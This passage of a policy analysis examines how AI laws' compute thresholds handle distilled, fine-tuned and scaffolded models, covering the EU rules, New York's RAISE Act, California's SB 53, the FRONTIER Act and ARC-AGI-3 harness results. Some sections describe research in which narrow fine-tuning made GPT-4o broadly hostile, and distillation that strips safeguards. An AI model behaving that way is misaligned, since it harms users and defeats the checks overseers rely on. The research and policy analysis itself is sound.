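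The floor would have made the student in the example a borderline case. On chips that perform 10^15 operations a second at 40% utilisation, its training takes 1.25 million chip-hours. That costs $3.75 million at $3 an hour, below the floor, but exactly $5 million at $4 an hour. The bill required developers to use average published cloud prices in the United States, so the choice of price list could have decided whether the law covered the model. The cost of generating the teacher's text would probably not have counted, because the bill defined compute cost as the cost of the "final training run".

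The bill's definition of distillation also had gaps. It covered only supervised learning, so a developer could have argued that it excluded a student model trained by reinforcement learning, with the teacher model scoring its attempts. The student had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", but the bill provided no test of similarity. The teacher also had to be over the 10^26 threshold, so the clause did not cover a student of a student.

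A larger limitation was that duties fell only on "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A company that trained the teacher in the example would easily have passed that threshold. An outside company that distilled the teacher for $6 million would have had a frontier model but no duties until it had trained 17 such students. In practice, the clause applied mainly to companies that distilled their own models.

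Very few models would have met the $5 million floor at first. In mid-2025, Zvi asked o3-pro, an OpenAI model, how many distilled models had cost more than that, and the answer was "probably none", with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception. Its forecast was that by 2029 about six American companies would be training frontier models and about six more would be distilling above the floor. These are only a chatbot's estimates, but they give a fair idea of how narrow the clause was.

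New York repealed the distillation clause after the governor negotiated changes to the bill. In December 2025, Governor Hochul crossed out the bill's text and substituted something close to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the original bill later that month after legislators agreed to amend it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that uses California's definition of a frontier model. Hochul signed that act on 27 March 2026, about fourteen weeks after the original bill.

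Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to her memorandum as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That would be a fair criticism of "similar or equivalent capabilities", but the memorandum was about the whole bill. A likelier explanation is that she wanted New York's definitions to match California's, which did not mention distillation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes a compromise in which the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, saved several original provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Distillation was not among them, so it was probably not a priority for either side.

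### California and the federal bill

SB 53 has no rule on distilled models, as A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* points out. The law's compute count covers the original training run and any modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a student model starts from random weights, its original run is its own training, and the teacher's 3×10^26 operations belong to a different model. It is arguable whether the compute the teacher uses to write the student's training text counts toward the student's total, but at these sizes including it would not change the result.

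If a developer instead makes the student by pruning the teacher's weights, retraining it looks very much like modifying a preceding foundation model, in which case the compute from the teacher's original training run counts toward the student's total. The developer would argue that a model with a tenth of the parameters is a new model. The statute does not specify how much of the old model has to remain, and New York and Illinois have the same gap.

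The US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same wording, with "substantial" in place of "material". But it defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature or a release of its weights. This definition does not fit distillation well. The Under Secretary also could not extend the Act to student models by lowering the compute threshold.

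Model expansion, which Pistillo and Villalobos also examine, raises the same problem, but goes from a small model to a larger one. A developer copies a small trained model into part of a larger one and trains the whole, or just the new parts, which saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. The Commission would count the small model's training because its weights are in the new model, and the state laws probably would too, but neither adjusts for the saving. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest halving the thresholds for expanded models, to 5×10^25 in the United States and 5×10^24 in the EU.

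### Own models, licensed teachers and copied outputs

When a company distils its own model, it knows how much compute was used to train both the teacher and the student, and it can hardly claim not to know what the teacher can do. Under the American state laws, the company is already a frontier developer because it trained the teacher. But the student is not a frontier model under those laws, so the company doesn't have to publish the report required when it releases a new frontier model.

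Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a company could exploit this by training a teacher above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling only a student below the threshold. They call the hidden model an "incognito" teacher. A large company in California would still need a safety framework and would have to send the state summaries of the risks from using the teacher internally, but the public would get no report on the student model it was using. Pistillo and Villalobos add that the manoeuvre works only if regulators fail to look for unreleased models.

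A licensed third party either buys the teacher's outputs or uses an open model whose licence allows distillation. In Europe, it becomes the provider of a new model and must count the compute used to generate any non-public text it bought. It may be unable to calculate this, because sellers of closed models seldom publish the number of active parameters. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would accept a reasonable estimate based on what outsiders know about the model and the market price of compute. In the United States, such an estimate would rarely matter, because no state counts the compute used to train the teacher, and generating the purchased text is unlikely to take enough compute to push the new model over a threshold.

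Some companies also collect a rival's outputs without permission, which became a political issue in Washington in 2026. Anthropic says it caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek had used ChatGPT's outputs to build a copy without safety guardrails, as The Edge Singapore reported, and Google has published similar findings. In April, the White House issued a memorandum accusing entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The companies' evidence comes largely from their own account records, and they have a commercial interest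 in the outcome. So many fake accounts are hard to explain innocently, but they do not show how much of a rival's ability came from the copied text.

Counting the compute the teacher used to write its answers would add almost nothing to the totals for models trained through these campaigns. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, and the teacher had 4×10^11 active parameters, the writing took about 2.6×10^22 operations, or a quarter of one per cent of the European threshold. Counting the compute used to train the teacher would have a large effect, but the rival would have to report it and so admit to the copying. A regulator could use the accuser's records instead, but it would then have to settle a dispute between competitors before it knew whether the law applied.

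The safety case for covering these students is stronger than the case for covering the others. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, warns that a distilled model may keep a frontier system's capabilities but lose its safeguards. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds that the copied abilities then spread through openly released models. Yet Congress has so far treated the problem as theft. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced on 22 April 2026, would create a public list of the entities responsible and allow sanctions against them. Listing a company would not classify its model as a frontier model or require the company to test it.

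The state laws would not necessarily bring such a campaign to a regulator's attention either. New York's original act required developers to report "unauthorized use of a frontier model" if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's replacement refers instead to unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, and distillation uses a model's outputs without accessing its weights.

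### Whether to count the teacher's training

Casper and colleagues argue that a developer should count everything that goes into a project, including the training of a teacher model, because developers could hide compute in any exempt activity. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, another DeepSeek model that V3 had learned from. The example also shows that the total can be awkward to calculate, because R1 was built from V3's base model and adding R1's full count to V3's would count the same pretraining twice.

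One objection to the rule is that it would cover almost every model. Text by ChatGPT and its competitors is all over the web, and many developers use a strong model's answers in post-training. If training on any such text meant counting the teacher's 3×10^26 operations, a model with a few million parameters built for a class project would be a frontier model. The only reason to count compute is that it is a guide to capability, and it would no longer be one.

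Casper and colleagues avoid much of this by exempting resources, such as ordinary web text and open models, that a developer gets free and that anyone else could get too. To stop a company from releasing half-finished parts to get them exempted, they suggest that regulators could still count anything the same developer had openly released within, say, the previous six months. The remaining resources are mostly teacher models that the developer trained itself or paid to use. This much smaller group still includes a commercial model from which a company buys a hundred answers.

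Pistillo and Villalobos offer two other remedies. One is to cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold. The other is to make the threshold ten times lower for distilled models, at 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The student in the example would be covered everywhere under the first proposal, but only in the EU under the second. They argue that the burden would be small, because at the end of 2024 fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 operations and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. Those numbers support only the second proposal, since the first has no minimum size and could cover teams as small as the six people who, they note, built Orca.

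Distillation makes a student somewhat more capable than its compute suggests, but not equal to its teacher, so the lower threshold is the better match. Its weakness is the factor of ten, which is larger than the saving of 2.5 in the direct comparison. Using 2.5 instead would put the European threshold for students at 4×10^24, and the student in the example would fall below it. A regulator would also have to decide how much teacher-written text makes a model "distilled", since most developers now use some.

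Counting only a share of the teacher's compute does not avoid these choices. The teacher in the example wrote a tenth of the student's text, and a tenth of its training compute is 3×10^25 operations, which is above Europe's threshold but below California's. The share could instead be based on how much of the teacher's output went to the student. If the teacher writes 10^15 tokens for all its users over its lifetime, the student received a thousandth of them, and the share falls to 3×10^23. Both methods are defensible, but their results differ by a factor of 100. Neither accounts for which text mattered, even though a small amount can matter, as with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, which were a tiny part of what its student had read.

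The objection about covering everything has much less force against a rule like New York's original one, which did not add the teacher's compute to the student's. It covered a student if the teacher was a frontier model, the student was similarly capable, and the student had cost enough to be worth regulating. This test is workable when a company distils its own model, because that company holds all the evidence. It is much harder to apply to a licensed customer and nearly useless against a rival that hides which model it distilled. Covering those students requires either a trigger based directly on their abilities or a regulator with the power to designate them.

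A floor in dollars would also need regular adjustment. At $3 a chip-hour, New York's $5 million bought about 2.4×10^24 operations. If the price of computing halved, the same sum would buy 4.8×10^24, and a developer could use twice as much compute to train a student model without reaching the floor.

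## Fine-tuned and modified models

A company that fine-tunes another developer's model changes its finished weights, usually at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. Whether the result is legally a new model and which company is responsible for it are separate questions. A developer that heavily retrains its own model may still have the same model in law, with the same continuing duties. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records may have no duties as the provider of the resulting model, even if that model behaves quite differently from the original.

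### Changes by the original provider

The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pretraining run, even if the provider, or a contractor working on the provider's behalf, later modifies it. The provider must keep the documentation up to date for as long as the model exists. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing that risk, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

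The rule can also benefit providers. The grace period for models on the market before 2 August 2025 covers a model's whole lifecycle. Read literally, this gives a provider until August 2027 to comply, even if it released a model in July 2025 and then doubled the model's training compute in 2026. A rival that started a new pretraining run and released a similar model in 2026 had to comply at once. Providers therefore have a reason to keep building on old models during the two-year grace period.

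An earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025), was stricter. A provider's own changes could produce a distinct model if they used more than a third of the relevant threshold, or roughly 3×10^21 operations for general-purpose models and 3×10^24 for those with systemic risk. A reinforcement learning run of 2.4×10^25 operations, like the one in the worked example on counting, would have used about seven times the higher figure. Large providers would have needed separate documentation and a separate risk assessment after each such run. The final rule does not require this, but "the same model" may come to have little in common with the one the provider first assessed.

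It can be unclear who has modified a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service. The customer uploads examples, but the developer runs the training and the customer never receives the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would favor treating the developer as the modifier. The rules for outside modifiers therefore matter mostly for open models and licensed weights.

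### The one-third rule

Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies another company's model, known as a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of a significant change.

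For an original model trained with 5×10^26 operations, the threshold is about 1.7×10^26. That much computing costs about $350 million at $3 per chip-hour, using the same chips as in the distillation example. The Commission accepts that few modifications may be this large at present and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

The Commission chose a ratio because fine-tuning a larger model takes more compute. The same dataset takes ten times as much compute on a model with ten times as many parameters. Under a fixed threshold, a company could become a provider by fine-tuning a large model but not by fine-tuning a small one on the same data. With a ratio, the number of parameters cancels out, and a modifier becomes a provider when it trains on a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

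A threshold set as a share of the original model's training compute doesn't treat all models equally, because developers train on very different amounts of data. Suppose two models are the same size, but one was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 20 trillion. Fine-tuning on another trillion tokens takes half of the first model's original compute but only a twentieth of the second's, so the same work would make a company a provider if it modified the first model but not if it modified the second.

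The modifier also needs to know the original model's training compute, which few developers publish. If it cannot be expected to know this figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the threshold for that class of model, in effect treating the original as the smallest model that would have crossed the threshold. This is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model (a third of 10^25) and about 3.3×10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models (a third of 10^23).

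For the model trained with 5×10^26 operations, the fallback threshold is one-fiftieth of the threshold based on the model's actual training compute, and reaching it costs about $7 million instead of $350 million. Suppose a company fine-tunes this model with 10^25 operations, 2% of the original compute. If it knows the original figure, it is far below the threshold. If it doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the fallback applies and the company becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model. It must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The original developer could prevent this by publishing the model's training compute.

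The fallback also gives modifiers a strong reason to attempt an estimate. Anyone with an open model can count its parameters and, with a plausible figure for the training tokens, apply the standard formula. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so with an estimate of 5×10^26, the actual training compute could be anywhere from 3.5×10^26 to 6.5×10^26. Even the lowest figure in that range gives a threshold of about 1.2×10^26, far above the fallback.

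A modifier's duties after crossing the threshold depend on the original model. If that model poses no systemic risk, the modifier need only document its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need only cover the data it used. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties. The original provider keeps its duties, so both companies may have to comply, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out.

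The European Commission has been inconsistent about how firm the one-third threshold is. In its guidelines, one third is only an indicator and the test is whether the change is significant, so a small but dangerous modification could in principle count. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines are fuller, but a small company that had read only the FAQ could reasonably believe that staying below one third kept it from becoming a provider.

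### Several modifiers in a row

Suppose three companies fine-tune the same model one after another, each using 1.5×10^26 operations, or 30% of the 5×10^26 used to train the original. Together they add 4.5×10^26 operations, 90% of the original compute, and the final version may have little in common with the original. But no company exceeds the compute threshold on its own, so under the compute test none of the three is the final version's provider.

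The result is less clear if each company uses compute equal to 30% of the total it inherits, because the Commission has not specified which model in a chain is "the original".

| Modifier | Compute inherited | Compute added | Share of inherited total | Share of first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0×10^26 | 1.5×10^26 | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 6.5×10^26 | 1.95×10^26 | 30% | 39% |
| Third | 8.45×10^26 | 2.54×10^26 | 30% | 51% |

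No company crosses the threshold when the inherited totals are used as the baseline, but the second and third companies do when it is the first model. Using the first model seems to fit the Commission's reasoning better, because the first company did not create a new model under the Commission's test.

A single company might also make all three changes. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't settle whether to count these changes together, and advises modifiers to keep a running total. They probably should be counted together, because the Commission does this for everything the original provider does. Otherwise a company could stay below the threshold by splitting up its training.

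There is a related gap at the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose one company trains a model with 8×10^24 operations and another modifies it using 2.5×10^24 more. The finished model has taken 1.05×10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, but neither company has to notify the Commission. The first company's model is below the threshold, and the second company used only 31% of the original compute, less than the third that would make it a provider. With a single modifier, this can happen only if the original model took between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 operations, because adding less than a third to a smaller model would not bring the total to 10^25. A chain of modifiers would widen the range. If the second company had instead used 3×10^24 operations, it would have become a provider, and the compute used to train the original model would have counted towards its total, taking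 it past 10^25.

The AI Office's draft would have closed this gap. It treated a modifier as the provider of a systemic-risk model if the combined compute exceeded 10^25 and the modifier knew, or should have known, how much compute the original model used. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg) supported this test because it would stop companies from avoiding the duties by dividing development among themselves. The final rules for modifiers omit the test, so the Commission would have to designate such a model as posing systemic risk.

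### Who answers below the line

If a modifier uses less than a third of the original model's training compute, the guidelines don't specify who is responsible for its changes. Orrick infers that the original provider is, but the AI Act does not require the modifier to tell that provider anything. Orrick therefore recommends that providers use contracts to require modifiers to report changes promptly, allow audits and compensate the provider for any fines they cause.

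Contracts of this kind don't suit open models. A provider that restricts modification may lose the Act's open-source exemption, although the Commission allows proportionate safety terms. The provider would also struggle to audit thousands of unknown users who have downloaded the weights.

Hacker and Holweg think it makes little sense to hold the original provider responsible for fine-tuning it doesn't know about. They imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess the result, so they conclude that at least some modifiers must become providers. The Commission, however, argues that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above its one-third threshold will change systemic risk, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. It is reasonable to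 expect this of a company releasing open weights, since it knows that strangers will fine-tune them, but this still leaves nobody responsible for a particular version that turns out badly.

A company that modifies a model may also become its provider by releasing it under its own name. The AI Act defines a provider partly as a company that places a model on the market "under its own name or trademark". Orrick suggests that this could apply however small the modification. Hacker and Holweg draw a similar conclusion from the Act's rule on rebranded high-risk systems, which they apply by analogy, and add that using a neutral invented name would avoid this result.

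If a company becomes a provider by putting its name on a modified model, this exception could leave the one-third rule with little effect, because companies that sell modified models normally use their own names. DeepSeek used perhaps 0.04% of the original compute to fine-tune Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model, but released the result under its own name. However, the Commission has written that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant, which is hard to reconcile with treating a company as a provider because of its branding.

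### Two readings of the American text

The US state laws have no separate rule for downstream modifiers. Whether they are covered depends on one sentence in the laws' rules for counting compute, which appears almost word for word in the US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act. That sentence adds to the compute of the original training run the compute used for any later fine-tuning or other modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company spends about $2,000 on 10^21 operations to fine-tune another developer's model, which took 5×10^26 operations to train, it is unclear whether that company has trained a frontier model.

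On the broad reading, the company has trained a frontier model. Fine-tuning is a kind of training, and "a preceding foundation model" could be anyone's. The sentence also adds the compute from the original run to that from the fine-tuning, without requiring that one company did both. The total is therefore just over 5×10^26 operations, and the company is a frontier developer that must publish a report when it releases the model. If it were a bank with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the state laws would treat it as a large frontier developer. It would then need a safety framework and, in Illinois, a yearly audit, even though the fine-tuning experiment cost only $2,000. Most banks would avoid these heavier duties under the federal bill, because its definition of a large developer also requires at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years.

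On the narrow reading, only the computing done by the company itself counts. Modifying a frontier model is not training one, so the company would become a frontier developer only if its own work exceeded 10^26 operations. This avoids the absurd result for the bank, but it leaves no company responsible for the modified version, since the original developer neither made nor released it.

The narrow reading is the better one in California. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the person has used or intends to use, and a company that downloads a finished model has not used the computing power behind it. The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, but it relies on the same ambiguous sentence to measure that quantity.

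The narrow reading is harder to defend when both companies contribute a lot of compute. If one company trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and another adds 6×10^25, the total is 1.4×10^26, well over the threshold. The second company is a frontier developer under the broad reading, but neither company is under the narrow one.

### SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed this question. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning would then have been the new model's developer. Otherwise, the result would have been a derivative of the original model, and the original developer's safety duties would have extended to it.

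Anyone modifying a model could have applied this rule using only their own records. But a fixed threshold covers proportionally smaller modifications as models grow. The threshold of 3×10^25 operations is 30% of the original training compute if that was 10^26 operations, 6% if it was 5×10^26 and 0.6% if it was 5×10^27. The dollar condition would have made no difference at first, because that much computing costs about $62 million at $3 a chip-hour. The bill also would have held original developers responsible for every smaller modification, including changes to open models that they could neither see nor prevent.

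The lines can be compared for a company that fine-tunes a model trained with 5×10^26 operations, using the same chip prices as before.

| Rule | Modifier becomes responsible at | Share of original | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original figure known | More than 1.7×10^26 | 33% | $350 million |
| EU, figure unknown and impossible to estimate | More than 3.3×10^24 | 0.7% | $7 million |
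| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3×10^25, and over $10 million | 6% | $62 million |
| State laws, narrow reading | More than 10^26 | 20% | $210 million |
| State laws, broad reading | Any fine-tuning | Almost none | Almost nothing |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a change in how a model is deployed is a "substantial modification" only if it makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. One of the bill's examples is enabling a new fine-tuning capability. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a model with such a modification. The duty falls on the developer, not its customers, and applies when the developer lets customers fine-tune its model, which is also when it can most easily impose limits.

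The definition works well for that reporting duty but badly for the compute count, where the bill uses the same term. Releasing a model's weights, another of the bill's examples, takes no training compute, so it adds nothing to the count. A developer might also retrain a model heavily but offer it through the same service with the same features. The developer could then argue that it has made no substantial modification, because the way it deploys the model has not changed.

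The test is also partly circular, because a modification is substantial only if it requires a risk assessment. Each large developer would describe in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The bill gives the Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to set criteria by regulation, and which modifications count would depend heavily on those criteria.

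### How much a small fine-tune can change

All the numerical thresholds are based on the assumption that using more compute to modify a model changes it more. When the AI Office drafted its threshold in April 2025, it went further and assumed that no existing downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk.

Hacker and Holweg dispute the general assumption, citing research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. In the best-known experiment, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave almost none. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, the fine-tuning used about 3 million tokens. For a model first trained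 on 10 trillion tokens, the one-third threshold would be about a million times higher.

A control experiment poses an even bigger problem for compute rules. The researchers trained another copy of the model on similarly flawed code, but in these examples the user had requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. Both runs used about the same amount of compute, so no compute threshold, however low, could have distinguished them.

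The experiment does not show that the model became capable of causing a catastrophe. Hostile answers in a chat are very different from expert help with a weapon, and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is unlikely to teach a model much new science. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, stresses that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. A compute threshold is therefore a better guide to whether a modifier has added dangerous abilities than to whether it has weakened the training that keeps a model from misusing the abilities it already has. For a highly capable open model, weakening that training is probably the more serious danger.

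Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold but add what they call consequence scanning, in which the modifier considers what harm its changes could cause, how severe it would be and how likely it is. If the scan finds major risks, the modifier would become a provider no matter how little compute it used. Under this test, fine-tuning on hate speech would make the modifier a provider, but fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data normally would not.

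This test has the right aim, but it relies on modifiers to find risks that would bring them new duties. It may also cover too much. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses a law professor of a crime. They would treat that as a substantial modification because a scan would have revealed the danger of false claims about real people. By that standard, many companies that fine-tune on text about named individuals would become providers of general-purpose models.

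### Measuring changed behaviour directly

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models. In their preferred method, evaluators test and score both models in four broad cognitive domains, then calculate the distance between them by adding up the differences in scores, ignoring whether each score rose or fell. If the original scores 6, 5, 7 and 4, and the modified version scores 6, 6, 5 and 4, the distance is 0 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. A regulator would treat the modified version as a new model if the distance exceeded a set limit.

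A regulator that always compared a modified model with the original would notice changes that accumulate across several modifiers. If three companies in turn each raise the same score by one point, each version is only one point from the previous one, but the last is three points from the original. Changes in opposite directions would cancel out, which seems right because the model would be back where it started.

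A second method compares the two models' answers question by question on multiple-choice tests. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the method corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the models agree 85% of the time and the expected figure is 40%, the similarity is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Identical models that are certain of every answer score 1, and unrelated models score about 0. This method can detect narrow changes, but only in subjects the questions cover. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad profiles for that reason, and because a general-purpose model is defined by its range.

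Pacchiardi and colleagues' preferred method has a serious weakness. A model that has become hostile, or more willing to help with dangerous requests, may score exactly as before on tests of ability, so its distance from the original would be close to zero. They acknowledge that a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of propensities but leave this for later work. Without it, the method would probably miss the kind of change that Betley and colleagues found.

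The case for compute is that it is cheaper to measure and more predictable, since a company can work it out before it starts, as with new models. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that direct measurement may be "moderately burdensome" and that indirect measures are generally faster and cheaper. The AI Office took a similar view when it considered how to decide whether a model is general-purpose. It considered benchmarks too immature and called training compute an imperfect proxy but "currently the best metric for legal certainty".

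That argument is weaker for modified models than for new ones. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find it fairly easy to check whether they meet the criterion for general-purpose models, and a developer checking its own model against the 10^23 threshold needs only its own records. A modifier also needs the compute figure for the original model, and the threshold it must apply can change by a factor of fifty depending on whether it can get that figure. By contrast, anyone who has the weights of both versions can run the same tests on each.

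Compute could still serve as the everyday rule if experiments showed that it predicts changes in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues outline a test in which researchers would apply one method of modification in varying amounts to several models and measure how much each model's profile changes. If compute, the amount of data or some combination predicted the change well, a regulator could set its threshold accordingly. Different methods would probably need different thresholds, since some achieve similar changes with much less compute. They suggest starting with the few methods that account for most modified models. The Commission based its one-third threshold on an expectation that modifications of that size will change a model significantly, not on experiments of this kind.

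## Tools, ensembles and extra computing at run time

A system can also become more capable without any change to its weights. Its operator can let the model reason for longer, run many attempts and keep the best one, give the model tools and a memory, or have several models work together. These methods all use inference compute, which doesn't count toward the compute thresholds unless the developer trains on the output. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the EU threshold and the revoked American executive order as "silent" on inference. The state laws have the same gap because they count only training operations.

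### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next. Experimenters had already found that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the computing used, and Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) derive this pattern mathematically in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. Under this pattern, if going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens of reasoning raises a score from 40% to 50%, reaching 60% takes 100,000 tokens.

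ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tests the model on a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people who tried the same games. With ARC Prize's standard software, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at maximum. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2%, more than at low effort. The run at maximum effort cost the least, about $26,000 compared with $48,000 at medium effort, probably because a model that understands a game needs fewer turns to finish it.

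Repeated attempts work differently. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 50 attempts. That is useful only if someone can tell which answer is correct. A programmer can run tests on code, but nobody can quickly test whether a proposed pathogen would spread. Without such a check, the operator can take the most common answer, which helps when the model is usually right but not when it is right only 5% of the time.

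A system can also feed a model's errors back to it and prompt it to try again. ARC Prize (2025) reported in December that the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. A system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at about $30 a puzzle. Some of the difference in scores may come from the underlying models rather than the extra spending.

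Ansari suggests that repeated sampling and longer reasoning may let a model trained with 10^24 operations do what would otherwise require one trained with 10^26. These figures are illustrative, and no single ratio can hold for all tasks. The reduction in training compute should be larger for tasks whose answers are easier to check.

### Tools, memory and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

Benchmark makers usually call the scaffolding around a model a harness. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out much of the game again each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the remedy, which was to enable one setting that kept the reasoning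 between turns and another that summarised old material instead of cutting it off.

ARC Prize then began testing models both ways. GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% on the standard harness to 99.9% on an adapter that uses these two features. Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning, because Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter even with reasoning switched off, well above its result at maximum effort on the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the same comparison.

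The gap persisted with the next model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached this score with the adapter but got 70.3% on the standard harness. The gap was larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% and 49.8% respectively.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair way to compare companies, while OpenAI argues that every benchmark measures the setup as well as the model. ARC Prize has the better case for comparing models. A regulator who wants to know what the public can do with a model should give more weight to the adapter score, because the adapter relies on features that the provider built for its customers.

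Scaffolds built for a particular kind of task can add even more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% without the company's software.

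These results come from puzzle games, and developers can study the public ones before they design a scaffold. The results don't show that the same software would improve a model's help with a weapon as much. But the methods are fairly general. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own maze solver, a program that predicted how guards moved, and another that compared those predictions with the game. A model could use the same approach to map a computer network.

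Much smaller models can benefit too. In June, Tufa Labs won a stage of the 2026 contest with a small open-source model that writes and runs Python code (ARC Prize, 2026). The team later won the whole ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. The contest used its own hidden games, so this score isn't directly comparable with Astra's 70.3%. Still, a small model of this kind would be far below the American threshold.

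### Several models working together

A developer can also divide a task between models. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, in which one network proposed moves and another judged the resulting positions. Today's systems often have one agent that plans, several that do the work and another that checks it.

Suppose five models vote on yes-or-no questions, and each model alone is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than a single model. Real models fall somewhere between these cases, because developers train them on much of the same text.

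Zeng and colleagues also combined two models. Claude Opus 4.8 played every game first, Claude Fable 5 replayed any game on which Opus scored below 80, and the system kept the higher score, for a result of 98.98%. This is weak evidence that combining models helps, since Fable 5 might have scored nearly as well alone. The method also relies on the benchmark's own scores, and a user with a real problem has no similar score to tell when the first model has failed.

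### Five models at 4×10^25

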